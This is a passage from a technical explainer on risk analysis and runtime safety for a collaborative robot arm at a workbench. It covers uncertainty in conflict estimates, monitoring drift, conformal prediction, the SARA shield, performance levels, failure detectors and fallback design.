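| Misreading when the arm works | 0.02 to 0.10 | 20 to 51 | 0.8 |
| Slips | 0.005 to 0.03 | 29 to 39 | 0.8 |

The ordinary misreading rate largely determines the number of unexpected cycles but has no effect on conflicts, so the plant would learn nothing more about the danger by refining its estimate of 0.05. Conflicts depend mainly on the misreading rate during silent failures, which has no effect on the number of unexpected cycles.

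It should stage silent failures instead, with the arm slowed and padded. If workers misread 20 of 50 staged failures, the true misreading rate probably lies between 28% and 54%, which narrows the estimate from 0.1–1.6 conflicts per shift to about 0.6–1.1.

Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. The calculated number of conflicts per shift is 0.04 with both inputs at their lowest values and 3.2, or 80 times as many, with both at their highest. An assessor who reported only a single figure of 0.8 would hide this range.

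A comparison between two designs can be much more reliable than the estimate for either one. If a redesign turns four fifths of the silent failures into announced stops, the number of conflicts falls by a factor of five, whether it started at 0.04 or 3.2, as long as the worker misreads the remaining silent failures at the same rate. The improvement will be smaller if those remaining failures are also the hardest to notice.

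### States and rates that nobody has

The workbench's definition of a conflict leaves out a case that could be more common than all the others. The worker may reach out of habit when the arm is correctly moving to the bin. If a tenth of the 392 fault-free cycles are bin trips and the worker misreads 5% of those, this happens about twice per shift, compared with 0.8 conflicts. The worker probably misreads bin trips even more often after a long run of hand-overs. The designer may be relying on the protective stop to deal with these reaches, but nobody can tell how often the stop will be needed until the calculation includes them.

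Searching a detailed simulation sometimes reveals states that the engineers left out of their model, which no calculation using that model could find. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) had a learning algorithm control a simulated person near a factory transport robot and rewarded it for creating risky situations. When the reward was based on the worst moment of each run, the algorithm caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 test configurations. One strategy it learned was to approach through a gap between the areas covered by the robot's two laser scanners.

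This shows that a collision can happen, not that it is likely, since real workers don't practise causing collisions. The algorithm was also little better than random walking at finding different types of collision, and some versions collected rewards without being useful as a test. Still, it is very useful to learn about a gap between two scanners before delivery. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) has the related aim of making the search for hazards depend less on expert judgement.

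Rates are as hard to obtain as states. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020), a review of ways to model people, points out that data from phones and cameras can show someone crossing a room but are too coarse to capture a person handing an object to a gripper. Detailed models of human thinking exist, but they are large, take special training to use and must be simplified before a model checker can handle them.

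Askarpour also gives the main economic argument for using probabilities, which is that engineers can save money by leaving out an expensive remedy for an extremely unlikely error. This is sensible when the probability comes from data, but a guessed probability can be used to justify leaving out almost any remedy. If the remedy is cheap, such as a light sensor on the wrist, installing it is better than arguing over the exact probability. Recordings of people's movements can later replace some of the guesses with statistical limits.

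A model can also become too large to compute. Suppose the workbench model has ten arm positions, three states of the light, two camera readings and five possible places for each of the worker's hands. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 1,500 combinations. If the engineer tracks each hand on a grid of 1,000 points instead, the number rises to 60 million. A second worker tracked the same way would bring it to 60 trillion.

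The usual answer is to simplify, for example by reducing the hand's position to "in the arm's path" or "clear". Another is to split the problem, as *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) does for a Portuguese vineyard where people pick grapes, robots monitor the vines, and either can photograph leaves to identify the variety. The software first finds a workable plan while ignoring uncertainty. It then adds failure probabilities and retries to that plan and uses a model checker to look for versions that succeed at least 95% of the time at low cost. The model checker doesn't have to examine every possible plan, but it could miss a good one that differs too much from the first.

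In this vineyard, a robot's photograph succeeds 97% of the time, and the robot may retry up to ten times. If the attempts are independent, a single retry raises the success rate to 99.91%. If the photograph failed because of mud on the lens, all ten retries will probably fail too, just as BERT 2's sensors kept missing a gentle pull.

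## Keeping the robot within its predicted behaviour during use

The estimate of 0.8 conflicts per shift holds only while the workbench stays as it was when the engineers analysed it. A few months later, the worker may have stopped looking at the light, an update may have made the arm faster, or the plant may have switched to darker gloves. Any of these changes can make the analysis wrong, even if no part breaks. The plant therefore has to keep comparing the bench with the analysis, and the arm needs built-in protection for the time before anyone notices a difference.

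### Comparing intended and actual behaviour

Engineers on the RECOLL project checked whether workers and a robot stayed in their intended regions at a station for handling machining pallets. Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues describe the method in *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the University of York. The engineers first list the regions that the person and the robot should occupy during each action. They then track points on both with cameras or other sensors, and compare the actual regions with the intended ones at every instant. If the two differ in many samples, the model behind the risk analysis fits the real work poorly. Fogliazza and colleagues consider this only a first hint that the model is missing hazards.

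At the workbench, for example, the worker's hands should stay out of the arm's path during a bin trip. Suppose the analysis assumed a hand would be in the path in 2% of samples, and the plant measures 2% in the first month but 9% in the sixth (invented figures). By the sixth month the analysis no longer fits, but the measurement doesn't show why. The worker may be reaching into the path out of habit, or someone may have moved the screwdriver rack.

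The RECOLL engineers also measured distances. Their robot stopped when a person came within 0.5 metres, except in tasks that required closer contact. At the workbench, the worker is nearly always that close, so the distance is informative only if the action in progress is also known.

Counts of near misses vary by chance, so the plant should decide in advance how many would justify reopening the analysis. At an average of 0.8 conflicts per shift, ten shifts will have eight on average, and 14 or more about 3% of the time. Reopening the analysis at 14 would therefore cause few needless reviews, and would detect a doubled rate in about 73% of ten-shift periods. Needless reviews would be more common if a sticking light caused conflicts in clusters.

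Some changes justify repeating part of the analysis immediately:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New software or a new network | The forecasting test, the staged failures and the calibration of any detector |
| New gloves, tools or lighting | The camera's error rates and the calibration |
| New workers | The forecasting test with those workers |
| A new part, bin or task | The list of failures and errors, then the whole calculation |

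### Conformal prediction, step by step

Software can also attach a margin of error to each prediction while the arm is working. In conformal prediction, engineers use a predictor's past errors to turn its single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For the position of the worker's hand half a second ahead, it works like this:

1. Engineers record 19 reaches that they did not use to train the predictor, and have it predict each one.
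2. They measure the error in each prediction and sort the errors. In centimetres, these are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 21.
3. They choose an acceptable miss rate ε, here 10%, and calculate (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18, rounding up if necessary. The 18th smallest error is 14 centimetres.
4. For each new reach, the software draws a sphere with a radius of 14 centimetres around the predicted position. The hand will be inside it with a probability of at least 90%.

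If the new reach resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and 18 of those places are within the limit. This holds even for a poor predictor, which just gets larger spheres. Nineteen recordings are too few for 99% confidence, because the limit would have to be the 20th smallest of 19 errors. The engineers need at least 99 recordings for 99%, and 9,999 for 99.99%.

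Exchangeability is the condition that new cases resemble the calibration data. It fails if the worker starts hurrying or a new worker takes over, but the software will still draw 14-centimetre spheres.

The 90% is also an average over slow and sudden reaches. If 85% of reaches are slow, the sphere could contain the hand in 97% of those and in only half of the sudden ones. The 90% is an average over possible sets of 19 recordings too, and about one in ten of those sets would give a sphere that contains the hand less than 81% of the time.

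### A shield that always keeps a stop available

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, used conformal prediction to keep a robot arm away from people. Their software estimates the positions of 13 of a person's joints from camera images. It uses the last two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds, and draws a sphere around each predicted joint. The sphere's size depends on the software's estimate of its uncertainty, so it grows when, for example, something hides an elbow. Thumm and colleagues calibrated each sphere to contain its joint 99.99% of the time.

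The spheres go to a safety program called SARA shield. Before each small step, the shield adds a complete stop to the arm's intended movement and checks whether the arm could touch the person before it stops. If contact is impossible, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, the arm continues on the last movement that passed the check, which already ends in a stop. An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a checked stop available.

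The usual model, from the standard ISO 13855, assumes that a person can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. That forces the arm to stop for many movements the person will never make. Thumm and colleagues compared it with three ways of using their learned predictor on a public collection of recorded human movements:

| Prediction method | Median volume of the sets | Share of joint positions missed | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
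|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 | 0.686 m³ | 0.0005% | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, with a limit for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 0.016% | 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, with one limit for the whole movement | 0.413 m³ | 0.0001% | 1.91 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Learned predictor without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.68% | 1.61 × 10⁻² |

The second method, their main one, produces sets 7.6 times smaller than those of the standard model, but it misses 32 times as many joint positions. It also misses slightly more than the intended 0.01%, which may be because the calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another, making them imperfectly exchangeable.

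Their software also checks for unfamiliar images and movements. When it finds an unfamiliar image, it uses an earlier prediction instead of the new pose. This reduced interruptions by 24% and increased the average position error by only 1.9%. However, the conformal guarantee does not cover the reused predictions.

Thumm and colleagues then ran the system on a real arm. In every test, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it. But processing took a median of 66 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between images, and they have not yet established real-time guarantees. This version of the shield also rules out all contact, so the workbench would need their earlier version, which permits contact below the limits for pain and injury.

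### Performance level d and the 2.3 minutes

The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e, partly by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Robots that work with people commonly need level d, which covers probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶. Thumm and colleagues' bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one dangerous failure in about 120 years of continuous operation, falls just inside this range.

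They counted a contact as a dangerous failure if the shield had approved the movement. To estimate the rate, they took the predictions that had missed a joint and replayed them at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. Only four replays led to a dangerous failure, but the bound allows for about 21 in case four was a lucky result. The calculation is roughly:

900,000 checks per hour × 0.013 × (21.5 / 265 billion) = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

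Here 0.013 is the probability that a prediction misses at least one joint. The 99.999% confidence in the bound accounts for chance variation in the sampling, but not for a mistaken assumption about how people behave near the robot.

Thumm and colleagues call the bound "necessary but not sufficient" for level d because the standard also has requirements for the equipment. The control system needs a suitable architecture and has to detect enough of its own faults. Engineers must also guard against software faults and single causes that disable several safeguards at once. The camera system has only one channel, with no backup if it fails, so it can't meet a fault-tolerant category by itself.

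The bound also depends on how long people spend in the arm's path. In the simulation, a person was always within 10 metres of the robot, but in the arm's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. The worker at the workbench is in its path for the whole hour, 26 times as long. If the risk rises in proportion, the bound becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, far outside level d, and even 2.5 minutes per hour in the arm's path would put it outside that level.

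The version with one limit for the whole movement would still qualify on this measure, at about 5 × 10⁻⁷. It is probably the better choice for the workbench, although its larger sets would make the arm stop more often. With either version, the plant should measure how long the worker's hands are in the arm's path before relying on the result.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot that can't tell what a person wants should ask for help. Their system, KnowNo, plans with a large language model. Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", the model lists possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a score. The robot keeps every option whose score is above a calibrated limit. It acts when only one option remains and asks for help when several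 do.

Suppose the limit is 0.2, and a plastic bowl scores 0.55 and a metal one 0.30. The robot asks which bowl to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and its score had been 0.93, the robot would have acted.

In an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well, and without any help the robot chose correctly only 62% of the time. KnowNo completed only 76% of the tasks, as its guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the gripper can carry it out. In a food-sorting task with several steps, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, but a worker who faced that many questions might start choosing the first answer to save time, and the guarantee would fail because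 it assumes that people answer correctly.

To reduce the number of questions, *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets of options, and reports less need for help than with earlier methods. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the gap between choosing a plan and carrying it out. Its software samples ten movements that the robot's learned policy might make, predicts the outcome of each and describes that outcome in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and "none of the above" is always an option. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movement.

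When the robot moved a cup, people had to correct or answer it in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. When it inserted a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26% respectively. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step, so the figures may understate the interruption. They also recalibrate the software after each round of corrections, because the corrections change the policy and the old calibration data no longer represent it.

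Asking works best before the arm moves. If the arm reaches the worker's hands in 0.9 seconds, there is no time for a conversation.

### Detecting failures before they happen

Other software monitors a learned policy for signs that it is about to fail. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors only on successful runs, since nobody can record every possible failure. The detectors raise an alarm when a run differs too much from the successful ones. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Guessing would score 50%. These figures are flattering because they come from whichever detector did best in each setting.

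False alarms became much more common when conditions changed. When the towel was crumpled or a new colour, some detectors flagged nearly every run on the real robots, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky and might deserve a warning. They suggest recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions. A plant can do this when it introduces new gloves, but not when it hasn't noticed a change.

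Several newer detectors combine different signs of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its possible next actions are also unusually scattered. This prevents alarms about new situations the policy can handle, but would probably miss a network that is confidently wrong about a black glove. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model to discard harmless oddities. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that responds to jerky movements with one that is better at detecting a robot stuck repeating the same action.

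*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads the activity inside the policy's network and learns from the part of each failed run before things went wrong. The paper sets limits on both false alarms and missed failures, and counts a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the failure.

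When calibrated in 14 simulated test set-ups, the method gave no guarantee in four to seven of them, depending on the targets. In the rest, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40–86% of set-ups and the limit on missed failures in 57–90%. An older method always produced a threshold, but on new tasks it met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of set-ups, and a plant is better off with no threshold than with one that doesn't work.

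The detector performed much worse on a real robot doing new tasks. It scored 25.8 out of 100 for early detection, while random alarms would score about 20 at most.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate how likely an alarm is to be genuine:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Here π is the share of runs that fail, β is the minimum share of failures detected in time, and α is the maximum share of successful runs with a false alarm. In their tests the result was 58–71%, but only because failures were common. At the workbench, silent failures occur in 0.5% of cycles. With β at 80% and α at 10%, only 4% of alarms would be genuine. The worker would get about 41 alarms in a shift of 400 parts, fewer than two of them real, and would soon ignore them all. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.4%.

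### A fallback that people can recognise

When an alarm is genuine, the robot needs a safe fallback that people understand. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a "fallback ladder", which ranks the responses that are still possible without the failed components. Stopping is not always the safest response, since cutting the power may make the robot drop its load. A person can take over only if the handover is quick enough, and the robot needs a safe way to wait if it isn't.

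An emergency stop can fail on a humanoid robot, because the robot can't just cut its power and must instead move into a stable position. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that continually estimates whether the robot could reach such a position if someone pressed the stop button at that moment. Designers can then keep the robot out of states from which it couldn't stop safely.

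People may also misunderstand a stop. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a cleaning robot that stopped among passengers at an airport gate. The passengers could not tell whether it was letting them pass. When they began to walk around it, the robot started again, and they had to hurry out of its way. Similarly, the worker at the bench might lean in to look after an unexplained stop, just as the arm restarts.

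A sudden stop can also surprise a worker who has timed a movement to match the arm's. They may already be closing their fingers where the part should have been, or jerk back into the edge of the bench. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) treats such involuntary movements as a hazard in their own right. They may also be faster than a safety system is designed for, since Thumm and colleagues excluded recordings in which anyone moved faster than 2 metres per second.

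A robot could hesitate before it stops, as people do when they reach for the same thing. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In *What should a robot do?* (2012), human-like hesitation did not significantly change the team's performance or people's view of the robot, compared with abrupt avoidance. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) found that a robot that used hesitation to negotiate who goes first got better results than one that just stopped. However, according to *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), people hesitate for several reasons, including to show doubt and to negotiate right of way. A worker might therefore think a hesitating arm is giving way when its software is only uncertain. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) similarly criticises most methods for not distinguishing between kinds of robot uncertainty.

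A worker may not be able to tell when an arm run by a learned policy is waiting, because such policies constantly produce small motions. Song and colleagues found that these motions made the start of a movement hard to time. A separate controller should therefore hold the arm completely still during a fallback.

The workbench might use this ladder:

| Situation | Fallback | What the worker sees |
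|---|---|---|
| The software can't tell whether the hands are free | Wait above the tray before choosing | The arm is still, and the display shows a question mark |
| A hand approaches during a bin trip | Slow down, then back away | The arm retreats the way it came |
| The camera image freezes | Make a controlled stop and keep hold of the part | The arm is still, and the light flashes red |
| The power fails | Mechanical brakes hold the arm and the gripper | The arm is still, and a battery-powered light flashes red |

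The later steps need fewer working components. Backing away requires a working camera, for example, so it can't be the response to a frozen image. The designer should include each fallback in the forecasting test and ask people what the arm is doing and whether it is about to move again.

### Noticing errors from people's reactions

The worker may notice an error that every detector has missed. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a system that monitors people's faces and speech for reactions to robot errors. If it detects a reaction while the robot is moving or within three seconds afterwards, the robot pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says yes, the system becomes less sensitive for a while to limit false alarms.

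Half of the 28 participants used this system, and the others had to report errors themselves. With the system, the average time to detect an error was 9.0 seconds instead of 11.2 in an assembly task, and 4.8 seconds instead of 6.7 in a packing task. The system dealt with every error in both tasks, but participants could still report errors, and their reactions alone revealed only 38.5% of the errors in the assembly task. Errors that nobody noticed did not count.

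These delays are far too long to prevent a collision at the workbench, but short enough to correct a misplaced part. The experiment also lasted only one session, and Stiber and colleagues warn that reactions may change as people get used to a robot. A worker who has seen the arm drop many parts may no longer react visibly.

### Designing for recovery

Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that engineers should design robots to recover from errors as well as try to prevent them. If a robot fails 5% of the time and its recovery also fails 5% of the time, the task fails only 0.25% of the time. As with the vineyard robot's retries, this figure holds only if the recovery doesn't fail for the same reason as the first attempt.

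Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's main example is a robot that sorts radioactive waste in a sealed box. If the robot has a poor grip on a sharp object, the right response depends on the cause. A slight drift in position may need only a small correction, while a failed motor may mean replacing the robot. They also want communication to work both ways, because people are good at spotting mistakes.

The workbench could have a "wrong action" button beside the stop button. When the worker pressed it, the arm would back away, show what it had been trying to do and wait. When the worker pressed "resume", the arm would take a new image and choose again instead of continuing. The decision log would record each press of the "wrong action" button, so the plant could count the presses along with the near misses and reopen the analysis if they became more common.
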